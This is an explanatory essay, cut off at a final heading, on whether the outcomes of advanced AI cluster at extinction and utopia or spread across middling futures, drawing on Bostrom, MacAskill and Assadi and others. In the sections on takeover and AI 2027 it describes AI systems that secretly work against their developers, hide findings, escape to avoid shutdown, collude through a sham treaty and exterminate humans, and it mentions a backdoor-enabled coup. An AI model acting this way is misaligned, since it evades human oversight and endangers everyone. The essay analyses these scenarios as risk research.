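# Bimodal versus continuous distributions of outcomes from advanced AI

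## What it means for outcomes to cluster or to spread

Advanced AI here means systems that can do most or all of the intellectual work people now do, and eventually do it better. Researchers usually call the first such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI) and their far more capable successors superintelligence. Many who study the subject think these systems could determine humanity's long-term future, because the systems, or whoever controls them, might gain enough power to make one arrangement of the world permanent. Some expect either extinction, or something about as bad, or a future close to the best anyone could have hoped for. Others think an outcome in between is more likely, perhaps a world that is rich but unjust, or one where good and bad governments share the resources of space.

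The disagreement is about the shape of an outcome distribution, meaning the probabilities a person assigns to the possible long-run results of advanced AI, arranged from worst to best. A distribution is bimodal if it has two separate peaks. In this debate, the word also implies that one peak is near zero value, the other is near the best achievable value, and little probability lies between them. The last condition matters because a curve can have two peaks and still leave 40% of the probability between them. The rival view puts substantial probability on futures that are neither near-worthless nor near-best. People often call this view "continuous", meaning that futures come in all grades and that the middle grades are likely. The term is slightly misleading because in statistics a continuous distribution is one that spreads over a range of values instead of sitting on separate points, and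 it can have two peaks.

### Two curves

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, an undated post by the blogger Lovre, compares the two pictures. The first comes from what Lovre calls the standard story on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI risk. In that story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI. The result is roughly utopia if developers have by then solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend), and otherwise everyone dies. The corresponding distribution has peaks at about 0% and about 100% of achievable value. Lovre presents the story as a simplification that has become established in a community, and doesn't attribute it to any particular thinker.

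Lovre's own curve is broad because Lovre expects the future, like the present, to be a compromise among many parties. In Lovre's view, weaker AI systems would change the world, and on balance make it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Abilities would arrive unevenly, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics might be unremarkable at other things. Alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity would probably not use it for anything as ambitious as working out what everyone would want on ideal reflection and then doing it. Trade with AI systems may also be easier than people suppose. The post gives each reason only a sentence or two and includes no probabilities, so it is more an example of this view than evidence for it.

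A single number can summarize a bimodal distribution better than a continuous one. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The first thinks every other future is close to the best achievable, so the expected value of the future is about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (the best achievable). The second spreads the remaining 80% evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an expected value of 0.4, half as much despite the same "probability of doom".

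### What stands on the horizontal axis

Whether a set of futures looks bimodal depends on what is measured. If the measure is only whether humans survive, there are two possible results, so the outcomes must fall into two clumps. Human welfare is a finer measure, since a surviving population might be miserable, comfortable or blissful. A third measure is the share of its potential value that humanity achieves, and the same futures can fall at very different points on this scale than on the other two.

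*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future called "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time. They are all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, war has ended, and nature has been restored. This future is near the top of the welfare axis. But if value grows with the number of good lives, a civilisation that filled the galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system, which would put Common-sense utopia close to the bottom of the third axis. A reader who accepts the same facts but thinks the number of lives matters little will put it much higher.

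Humans could also survive in a future that sits beside extinction on the value axis. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi for the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes over the world, produces a future of almost no value, and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people preserve giant pandas.

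Outcomes can also be compared by level of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), sorted long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and "posthumanity", meaning a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. A civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering has, in every cycle, some chance of dying out and some chance of becoming posthuman. Unless those chances shrink fast enough, the cycle must eventually end. A plateau can last longer, for instance under a very stable regime with strong powers of surveillance, but it too becomes less likely over longer timescales. Probability therefore shifts over time towards extinction and posthumanity, which is a fairly good argument that outcomes cluster at two levels of technology. The argument does not carry over to value, because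 Bostrom's definition leaves open whether posthuman life is good, and a posthuman civilisation might use its powers well, badly or indifferently.

Most of the recent literature uses the third axis, and the numbers on it need a meaning. Moorhouse and MacAskill supply one through gambles. Give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, the value 1. Some other future is then worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction. More generally, if a future is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction with probability 1 − *p*, its value is

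*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

"As good as" here is a moral judgement about the outcomes and doesn't depend on how much risk a particular person likes to take. Equal differences on the scale count equally, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. A near-best future has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5. Values can also be negative. If a coin flip between a dreadful future and the best feasible one is as good as extinction, the dreadful future has a value of −1.

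Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many futures that seem wonderful fall below 0.5 under this definition. A 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction would therefore be better than the certainty of any of those futures, which they grant is not intuitively obvious. They also note that some reasonable moral views do not allow quantities of value at all. On such views, the question of whether value is bimodal has no exact meaning.

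Moorhouse and MacAskill set the top of the scale (1) at the best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of one's own distribution over how well things could go. This leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance of something better. Someone who expects tight physical limits on what civilisation can do will therefore have a different "1" from someone who expects loose limits, and their curves are not strictly comparable until they agree on a common ceiling.

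Distributions with the same average can have different shapes, even on an agreed scale. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. An average of about 0.1 among the surviving futures could mean that all of them are worth about 0.1. It could also mean that one in ten is close to the best feasible and the other nine are barely better than extinction, which is a bimodal distribution with a small upper peak.

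### One forecaster, two camps, a list of scenarios

Experts can disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe and still agree that a wide range of intermediate outcomes is possible if catastrophe does not occur. Imagine a survey in which half the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other half at 90%. A chart of their answers has two humps because the respondents fall into two camps. The chart doesn't show what either camp expects if there is no catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the future will be all or nothing, although people sometimes cite divided expert opinion that way.

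Pooling several people's forecasts can create or destroy peaks. If one forecaster is certain of a terrible outcome and another is certain of an excellent one, the average of their distributions is perfectly bimodal, though neither holds a bimodal view. In an example from MacAskill and Assadi, averaging a two-peaked distribution with a broad one puts too much probability in the middle for the result to count as two-peaked in the strong sense. A single forecaster who is unsure which of two distributions is right, and gives each some credence, also ends up with a mixture of them.

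A list of scenarios need not include probabilities. Bostrom describes four families of scenarios, including one catastrophe and one great ascent, and explains which become more or less likely over time, but the list alone is compatible with either a 1% or a 60% chance of extinction. Authors also choose how many scenarios to place in each part of the range. They tend to develop the extremes because extremes make clear stories, so a book with one chapter on doom and another on paradise is not evidence that the futures in between are improbable.

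### From trajectory changes to Dichotomy

The explicit thesis that futures fall into two clusters grew out of an argument about priorities. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom observed that the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling it forgoes a vast amount of good. He concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before speed and maximise the probability that settlement happens at all. From this he later derived a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or any other permanent and drastic loss of its potential, such as a global tyranny that never ends.

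Nick Beckstead objected in a post that the EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry dates to 27 May 2013. He accepted that the long-run future matters most, but denied that this alone makes preventing existential catastrophe the best way to improve it, because smaller changes might also last. By the world's trajectory he meant a rough summary of how the future unfolds, like a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and culture over time. A trajectory change was any alteration of those graphs, slight or significant. One of his examples was the framing of the United States Constitution, which could easily have been different but became hard to alter once it existed. Beckstead counted preventing a catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, whereas later texts such as *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* reserve the term for improvements that come about in some other way.

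Bostrom read the argument in advance, and Beckstead printed his reply beneath it. Bostrom pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since permanent confinement to a radically worse state is one. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many roughly equally plausible futures differ by degrees, the concept is less useful and a more complicated calculation is needed. Bostrom leaned towards the first possibility. He wrote that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and that many sufficiently good civilisations might over time approach the best possible course. He also allowed that some things, such as global values and the capacity to coordinate, might vary by degrees and affect the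 long-run result by degrees. Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question, and replied that without high confidence in it, nobody could conclude from the size of the future alone that preventing existential catastrophe should come first.

Thirteen years later, MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a definite claim, which they call Dichotomy and reject. According to Dichotomy, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution, with significant probability near zero, significant probability in a region of high value, and little between. This is supposed to hold "no matter what actions we take", meaning that no available action can move outcomes outside the two clusters.

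A forecaster can accept the first half of Dichotomy without the second. Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, the future has an even chance of being worth 0.01 or 0.95, because one of two rival groups will take everything and only one of them would use it well. Suppose also that diplomats could arrange a permanent and equal division of resources between the groups, which would make the future worth about 0.48 for certain. The forecast without the treaty is bimodal, but Dichotomy is false because an available action leads to a middling outcome. Such a division matters only if it lasts, so the debate relies heavily on the idea of lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Lock-in can happen at any level of value, and an existential catastrophe is lock-in at a drastically low level.

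There is some disagreement about how low a future's value must be to count as near zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.001 of zero. This margin allows for the likelihood that even a world under misaligned AI would contain something of slight value. By this threshold, a future worth 0.01 would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would lose 99% of the possible value.

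A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, draws the line for catastrophe much higher. The commenter argues that Maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, and that Bostrom would probably not have endorsed anything as strong as Dichotomy to defend it. A weaker claim might be enough to guide many decisions: most of the things that could become locked in and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. This version is harder to refute than Dichotomy, since a few credible futures in the middle would not contradict it. However, part of its strength comes from the generous threshold. With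 the line at 10%, much of what MacAskill expects to follow survival could count as catastrophe, so someone who shared all his probabilities could classify the same future as either a catastrophe or a narrow escape from one, depending on where they drew the line.

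## Arguments that outcomes will cluster at the extremes

The usual argument for a two-peaked future is a chain of five claims:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. A developer with a small lead soon has a decisive one.
3. That developer, or the AI system it has built, gains control of the world.
4. The control becomes permanent.
5. The future that becomes permanent is worth either almost nothing or nearly as much as the best feasible future.

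Only the claim about value is about how good the future will be. The others concern speed, power and time, and people who accept them can still disagree about the shape of the distribution.

### From a small lead to a single power

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts into three camps by the doctrine they hold. The dominance camp expects that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep it under control and gain overwhelming military and economic power. The extinction camp largely agrees about the speed and power of AI but expects humanity to lose control of it. The replacement camp covers everyone who thinks AI will do much of today's human work without giving one actor power over all the others or ending civilisation.

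The dominance and extinction camps give the same explanation of how a lead would grow. AI research now goes only as fast as human experts can do it. Once AI systems could do most of the work, its speed would depend on how good those systems were, and each improvement would help produce the next. Shortages of chips and energy could slow the process, but AI might relieve them, for instance by speeding up the design of better chips. Whoever reached this stage first, even by a little, would then move further and further ahead.

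Steady exponential growth is not enough to produce that result. If two companies both double their capability every month and one is a month ahead, the gap widens in absolute terms, but the leader is always exactly twice as capable as the follower. If the doubling time later falls to a week, a month's lead becomes about four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. So the argument requires either a growth rate that rises or a threshold of capability beyond which a month is long enough to disarm everyone else.

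Amadori and colleagues list technologies that might create such a threshold, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The leading country could then force every other AI programme to stop. But an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system could use it to overthrow the winning country's government, which Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup".

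*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form one. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and to technologies such as reliable lie detection, although he thought cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder. A decisive lead in AI was only one of the routes he described, and a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would also count as a singleton. His forecast therefore gives only limited support to the idea that one company or one machine will seize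 power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the best-known defenders of the view that control would pass to the AI system itself. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold this view expect developers to build superintelligence before they know how to make it pursue the goals they intend. They argue that nobody could correct it afterwards, because it would plan better than anyone trying to stop it. They also argue that it would eventually divert resources that people need to live, because most goals require energy and computing equipment.

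Amadori and colleagues, drawing on a Wikipedia list, give Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction from such a loss of control as above 95%. That forecast has one peak, because the remaining outcomes share less than 5% of the probability and hardly affect the overall shape, however good they are. Someone who expects two peaks must think that losing control and avoiding it are both serious possibilities, and that avoiding it leads to something close to the best outcome.

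### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned the chain into a story. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. By September 2027 an AI system named Agent-4 is doing much of OpenBrain's research, and the company's safety team finds signs that it is secretly working against them. At full strength, Agent-4 can speed up AI research about seventyfold, so a two-month lead is equivalent to nearly twelve years of ordinary research, and both companies treat it as a matter of survival. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings, one for each decision, and the vote is 6–4 in both.

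In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and takes on more and more of the economy and the armed forces. The American and Chinese systems then negotiate an apparent peace treaty between their countries that is actually a bargain between the two systems, enforced by a joint successor with no rival. In mid-2030 this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It covers the Earth with datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders, stores scans of human brains, and spreads through the solar system.

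In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to pause and investigate. Outside experts join the safety team, find that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries, and shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, and it speeds up research only about twentyfold. To protect its lead, the government merges the other American AI projects into OpenBrain, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A small group of executives and officials now directs the world's most powerful technology. A note in the scenario compares them to the "Conditioners" in an essay by C. S. Lewis, people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have that role.

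Most people would rate the value of the race ending close to zero. The slowdown ending avoids that result, but how good its future is depends on what a few powerful people want, and the vote to slow down does not ensure that they want what is best. The scenario's two endings therefore do not necessarily imply a forecast with two peaks. Some readers also doubt that the slowdown ending could happen. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on MIRI's website, praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path and says the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

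The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), ends between the extremes. Two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 escapes to avoid being shut down. It allies itself with DeepCent's system against an alliance of humans and an American system loyal to them. Neither alliance can be sure of beating the other, so they divide the universe. DeepCent's system gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the American system gets the last quarter for itself and its human allies. If value is proportional to resources, humans use their share perfectly, and the other systems produce nothing of worth, that future is worth 0.25.

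The scenario does not isolate the effect of a closer race, because its author also made alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent. He thought it equally plausible that the bargain would collapse into a world war, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic. Still, forecasters who believe in rapid self-improvement and hostile AI systems had to change only a few assumptions to reach a future in which humanity loses most of space but keeps the rest.

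### How control could become permanent

Dictators die, their successors want other things, and the officials who carry out their orders may change sides. AI could remove these weaknesses. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi draw on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who argue that an AGI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could maintain it indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes the procedure. The rulers write a constitution, train an AGI system to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it, and give the system enough power to do so. They store copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. Later they can reload the original and use it to check newer systems.

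Checking each new generation of enforcing systems against the original prevents small errors from adding up. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's goals, only about 37% of the original goals remain after a hundred generations. If every new system must instead match the stored original to within 1%, the hundredth generation is as faithful as the first. Human institutions have written constitutions, but they cannot ask their dead founders whether a new judge has understood them.

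A ruler could take power first and acquire this technology later. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years, uses that time to find ways to hold it for another twenty, and reaches AGI within those twenty. An outcome could also be permanent without a single ruler. They think a star system may be far easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker has to hit precise targets across light-years, while the defender can hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first division of space among several groups could last indefinitely.

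The procedure is open to doubt because it assumes that somebody can reliably give an AGI system a chosen goal, which is the unsolved alignment problem, or that a system with its own goals can preserve them. An enforcing system would also have to keep learning, which might change how it applied its constitution. A rule protecting "persons" could change meaning once digital minds existed, even if its wording stayed the same. The original could settle the matter only if it could judge a case its designers never imagined. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blogger who believes AI may lock in the long-run future calls his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report backs it.

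A more general objection is that, over a long enough time, nothing short of extinction changes where civilisation ends up. Empires and world wars seemed decisive at the time, but even a global dictatorship or a radical change in values might make no difference in the end. MacAskill and Assadi reply that, if this were right, it would support keeping human-originating civilisation in existence, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok, the rule of avoiding existential catastrophe in general. Work on AI alignment would then lose its high priority, because an AI system that killed every human would itself carry on a civilisation of human origin. They also think the objection is wrong, because AGI-enforced institutions and the settlement of space can make an event's effects permanent in ways that were not possible before. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, though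 this is a judgement and not a calculation.

If the wash-out objection is correct, the argument fails at the permanence step, but outcomes could still form two clusters for a different reason. If every surviving civilisation eventually reaches the same state, whatever happened to it on the way, the only two possible outcomes are extinction and that state. That state could have any value, though, and if it were worth 0.1, the two clusters would be close together near the bottom of the scale.

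### Permanence at every level of value

*What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, under which an AGI singleton with stable values locks those values in, whatever they are. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". He worried that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, since no flourishing neighbour would be left to overtake it, take in its refugees or give its reformers a model. Having a single permanent ruler therefore raises the stakes and removes the averaging that would occur if many independent groups shared the future, but it doesn't determine how good that ruler would be. MacAskill and Assadi likewise argue that a stable global dictator could create anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what he wanted.

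Let *q* be the quality of a civilisation's arrangements, from 0 to 1, when they become permanent. Lock-in by itself makes the value of the future equal to *q*. If *q* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the distribution of future value is flat. Speed, a decisive lead, control and permanence together therefore do not produce two peaks unless something else pushes middling cases towards the extremes.

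Two possible mechanisms would push outcomes toward opposite extremes. The first is that a powerful system pursuing goals even slightly off target would leave almost nothing of value. If that happened to every arrangement below 0.95, 95% of futures would end up near 0. The second is that any civilisation that is good enough improves until it is close to the best. If that happened to every arrangement above 0.05, 95% of futures would end up near 1.

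### Slightly wrong goals

The fragility of value is the belief that a small mistake in what one aims for can destroy nearly all the value of the result. The race ending of *AI 2027* contains an example. Training has left an AI called Agent-4 with a liking for human approval, among other drives. Once its successor controls the world, it breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices all day, look at readouts and approve of everything. They resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. People do value approval, but here everything that normally goes with it is missing.

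A small error in a planner's goal matters more when the planner has more power. Suppose a good life needs both happiness and freedom, that society has 100 units of resources to spend on them, and that the value of the result is √(*h* × *f*), where *h* is the amount spent on happiness and *f* the amount spent on freedom. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 50. Now suppose the planner cares only about happiness. A weak planner who can shift only ten units makes the division 60 and 40, and the value falls to about 49, a loss of 2%. A planner with the same goal but enough power to shift everything makes the division 100 and 0, and the value falls to zero.

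Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the same pattern in moral theories. Someone who values only pleasant experience and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both welcome better health care today. With enough technology, the first might turn people into something like undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider a disaster because hardly any preferences would be left to satisfy. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would also need to agree on which kinds of mind and which experiences contain the most of it. The essay compares people who agree today to two walkers who set off from the same spot. They are still close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart after a hundred miles.

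How much these examples prove depends on how the ingredients of value combine. The planner's loss is total because happiness and freedom are multiplied, so the value is zero if either is zero. If the value were √*h* + √*f* instead, the powerful planner would still achieve 71% of the maximum. People disagree about which formula is more accurate, and some ingredients, such as the absence of torture, are probably harder to do without than others. People may also reach good outcomes even if few outcomes are good. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Fragility makes a near-worthless future likely only if nobody with enough power is aiming accurately at what is good.

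The fragility of value is also a problem for the two-peaked picture because human rulers can have slightly wrong goals too. A committee that solved alignment but had a mistaken idea of the good would have a powerful system that faithfully carried out the mistake, not the utopia expected in the standard story. If value is very fragile, most futures in which humans stay in control belong near the bottom of the distribution, along with those in which they don't. Predicting a large peak at the top therefore requires a reason to expect the people in charge to find the right goals.

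### Drift towards the best

Bostrom suggests that sufficiently good civilisations approach the best possible course, which would be a reason to expect outcomes to cluster. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits the surface, while one that stays far enough away escapes. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%. They add that cultural evolution might also draw every civilisation to one state that is not especially good, in which case outcomes would cluster around that state instead.

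The simplest evidence for convergence is that people already agree about a lot. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that they do but considers this weak evidence. Most people value health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any other purpose, so the agreement may end when everyone has enough of both. Some agreement also results from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after long pressure from the American government.

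Evidence from the history of moral progress has similar problems. We judge the past by modern values, so history was bound to look as though it had been moving towards them. Much of the real progress happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens cannot do that, and farms now kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, because engineers could design them never to complain.

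A stronger argument starts from wealth. Most people want things for themselves and also care, at least a little, about doing good. Selfish wants are easier to satisfy, since a second house adds less to one's life than the first, whereas helping a thousand people may seem ten times as important as helping a hundred. Economists can represent such a person by the preference function

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

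where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on moral aims, *f* flattens as *x* grows, and *g* is a straight line. Take *f* = ln *x* and *g* = 0.000001*y*, with both amounts in dollars. The moral weight of one millionth looks negligible. An extra dollar spent on oneself adds 1/*x* to *U*, and an extra dollar spent on moral aims always adds 0.000001. The two are equal when *x* is 1,000,000. Below that level every dollar goes to the self, and above it every further dollar goes to *y*.

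| Total wealth | Spent on oneself | Spent on moral aims | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |
| $1 trillion | $1 million | almost all | 99.9999% |

The exact weight a person gives to doing good hardly matters once their wealth is large enough. If that weight were a hundred times smaller, the person would keep $100 million, so a trillionaire would still give away 99.99%. AI could make whoever controls the future millions of times richer than anyone is now. On this argument, a ruler with even a faint wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it, and only the rare person with no such wish would not.

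Some selfish wants, however, do not have diminishing returns. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies in the way collectors want stamps. If a term 0.000002*z* is added to the function, where *z* is spending on a collection of galaxies, the person gets twice as much from a dollar spent on galaxies as from one spent on moral aims, at every level of wealth. They spend the first $500,000 on ordinary comforts, everything after that on galaxies, and nothing on moral aims. Very rich people will therefore spend extra money on whichever want has the least diminishing returns, which need not be a moral one. Rivalry can have a similar effect. Anyone who wants only to be the richest person alive will stop caring about money after succeeding, but if many people want this, their combined demand for money has no limit.

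Billionaires today give away only a small share of their wealth. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that they have about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A billionaire with the preferences in the table would give away 99.9% of their wealth, not just part of the income from it. The essay treats the figure as only weak evidence of how the rich will behave in the future, and some billionaires may be planning to give later. But future technology will probably offer the rich many new ways to spend money on themselves.

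Even someone who spent nearly everything on moral aims might have the wrong aims. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a believer who uses the resources of the cosmos to build endless temples to a favoured god. In the preference function, *g* rises with *y* whether or not the spending does any good.

Convergence also requires that people find out what is right and then act on it, and a dictator could fail at either stage. He might learn what is right and not care. If knowing what is right would force him to care, he might avoid learning it, for example by making sure he never hears the arguments or by irreversibly committing his resources to his present purposes. *Convergence and Compromise* extends this to people in general. If there are objective moral truths, they may be strange enough that most people would not want to live by them. If there are none, people who reflect carefully from different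 starting points have no shared answer to find, and they would be very unlikely to all reach the same precise view of the good.

A defender of convergence can answer that many people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this caring about the good *de dicto*. Such people will be unsure which moral theory is correct, and they can treat one another's opinions as evidence. Theorems show that rational agents who begin with the same assumptions and learn one another's conclusions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. Agents who pool their information should therefore come to assign the same probability to each moral theory and so favour similar futures. This would not work for people committed to particular causes. If one person simply wants to help chickens and another cows, sharing information will not settle their disagreement.

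This answer works for the people it describes, but there may not be many of them. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that most people have a collection of things they like and directly want more of those things, and that many would regard the person they might become after endless reflection as an unwelcome stranger. The theorems also assume common starting points, which people with different moral outlooks lack. Even if people did agree, they would not necessarily be right. If everyone gave one theory a probability of 60% and its rival 40%, they might well choose a compromise between the two, and on either theory that future could be worth a good deal less than the best.

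According to the essay, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about moral convergence and about trade between people with different values raised his estimate to nearly 10%. After closer study, he lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

Convergence also takes time, and lock-in may happen first. Patient altruists, for example, might save more than other people and so own a growing share of the world's wealth over the centuries. *Convergence and Compromise* considers this possibility but says that the major decisions may come too soon for it to matter, and that patient people can also be selfish or wrong. In *AI 2027*, the contest for control lasts about three years. Anyone who expects both early, permanent control and a drift towards the best outcome has to assume that the winners will keep questioning their own aims,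 and acting on the answers, when nobody can make them.

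## Arguments for a broad middle of mixed futures

The two-peaked forecasts assume that one group or AI system ends up in control and uses almost everything well or almost everything badly. A middling future is possible if several parties with different aims share the world, or if a single ruler has aims that are only partly good. The first case requires an explanation of why no party takes everything. Proposed reasons include the slow spread of technology and the difficulty of stopping a spaceship.

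### What the middle could look like

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sketches five futures. In "Singularia", AI systems treat people as benevolent gods might and provide unlimited abundance. In "Paperclipalypse", they kill everyone, out of hostility or indifference. The other three worlds lie between these. In "AI-Fizzle", progress soon stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but far short of what people hoped for. In "Futurama", AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool, and on the whole it makes people healthier and less poor. "AI-Dystopia" has the same technology with worse results. Governments and companies watch everyone, a tiny elite gets rich while many people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order.

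Aaronson and Barak's list of AI scenarios includes Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. They compare this to disagreements about modern civilisation, which some judge by the billions it has lifted out of poverty and others by the inequality that remains. They deliberately chose extreme cases and assigned no probabilities, so their list doesn't show that middling worlds are likely. It also leaves the long run open, since a world could be Futurama for fifty years before anyone knew who would settle the stars.

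### Slow and uneven change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a gradual transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their idea of a "normal" technology includes ones as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. New methods may appear quickly, but adoption is only as fast as organisations can change. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slower still in places where mistakes do great harm, such as hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control and spending more and more of their work supervising AI systems.

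Slow adoption favours a divided world because it shrinks the advantage of being first. If a new system takes twenty years to spread through an economy, a company that is six months ahead gains little before its rivals copy it, and legislators have time to respond to the first accidents. The uneven abilities that Lovre expects also favour a divided world, since a system that is poor at persuasion would find it hard to take over a country. Lovre adds in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* that AI advisers that don't flatter their users could help voters cope with a world already too complicated for most of them.

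The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the companies that build AI. A hospital has to change its procedures and satisfy regulators before it can use a new system, but an AI developer can use it for research the same day. Faster research could then produce a decisive lead while most of the economy still worked in the old way. Slow adoption also doesn't rule out a bad outcome, since electricity spread gradually through dictatorships as well as democracies.

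### AI systems with partly good goals

A single AI system could produce a middling future if its goals were partly what its developers intended. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi point out that individuals may split their resources between selfish uses, things that are really good, and mistaken ideals. If an AI ruler did the same and put a quarter of its resources into the best uses, the future would be worth about 0.25.

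Having many goals does not guarantee such a split. In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with thousands of desires, nine-tenths of them easy to satisfy and the rest requiring all the nearby galaxies. The outcome that best satisfies this mixture need not include any happy humans, so in his view a thousand unintended goals are as dangerous as one. Barak replied that most people recoil from any aim that would use up even the Earth. He also thought that a system unable to foresee the distant future would be cautious about destroying a species that might prove useful.

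If Barak is right, humans survive, but perhaps only as a small protected population, like giant pandas today, while the AI system uses the galaxies for something worthless. A mixed outcome requires the system to keep devoting a sizeable share of its resources to good uses as those resources grow. Today's models can behave well in some respects and badly in others, but none has had to divide vast resources among its aims.

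### Dividing the world and the stars

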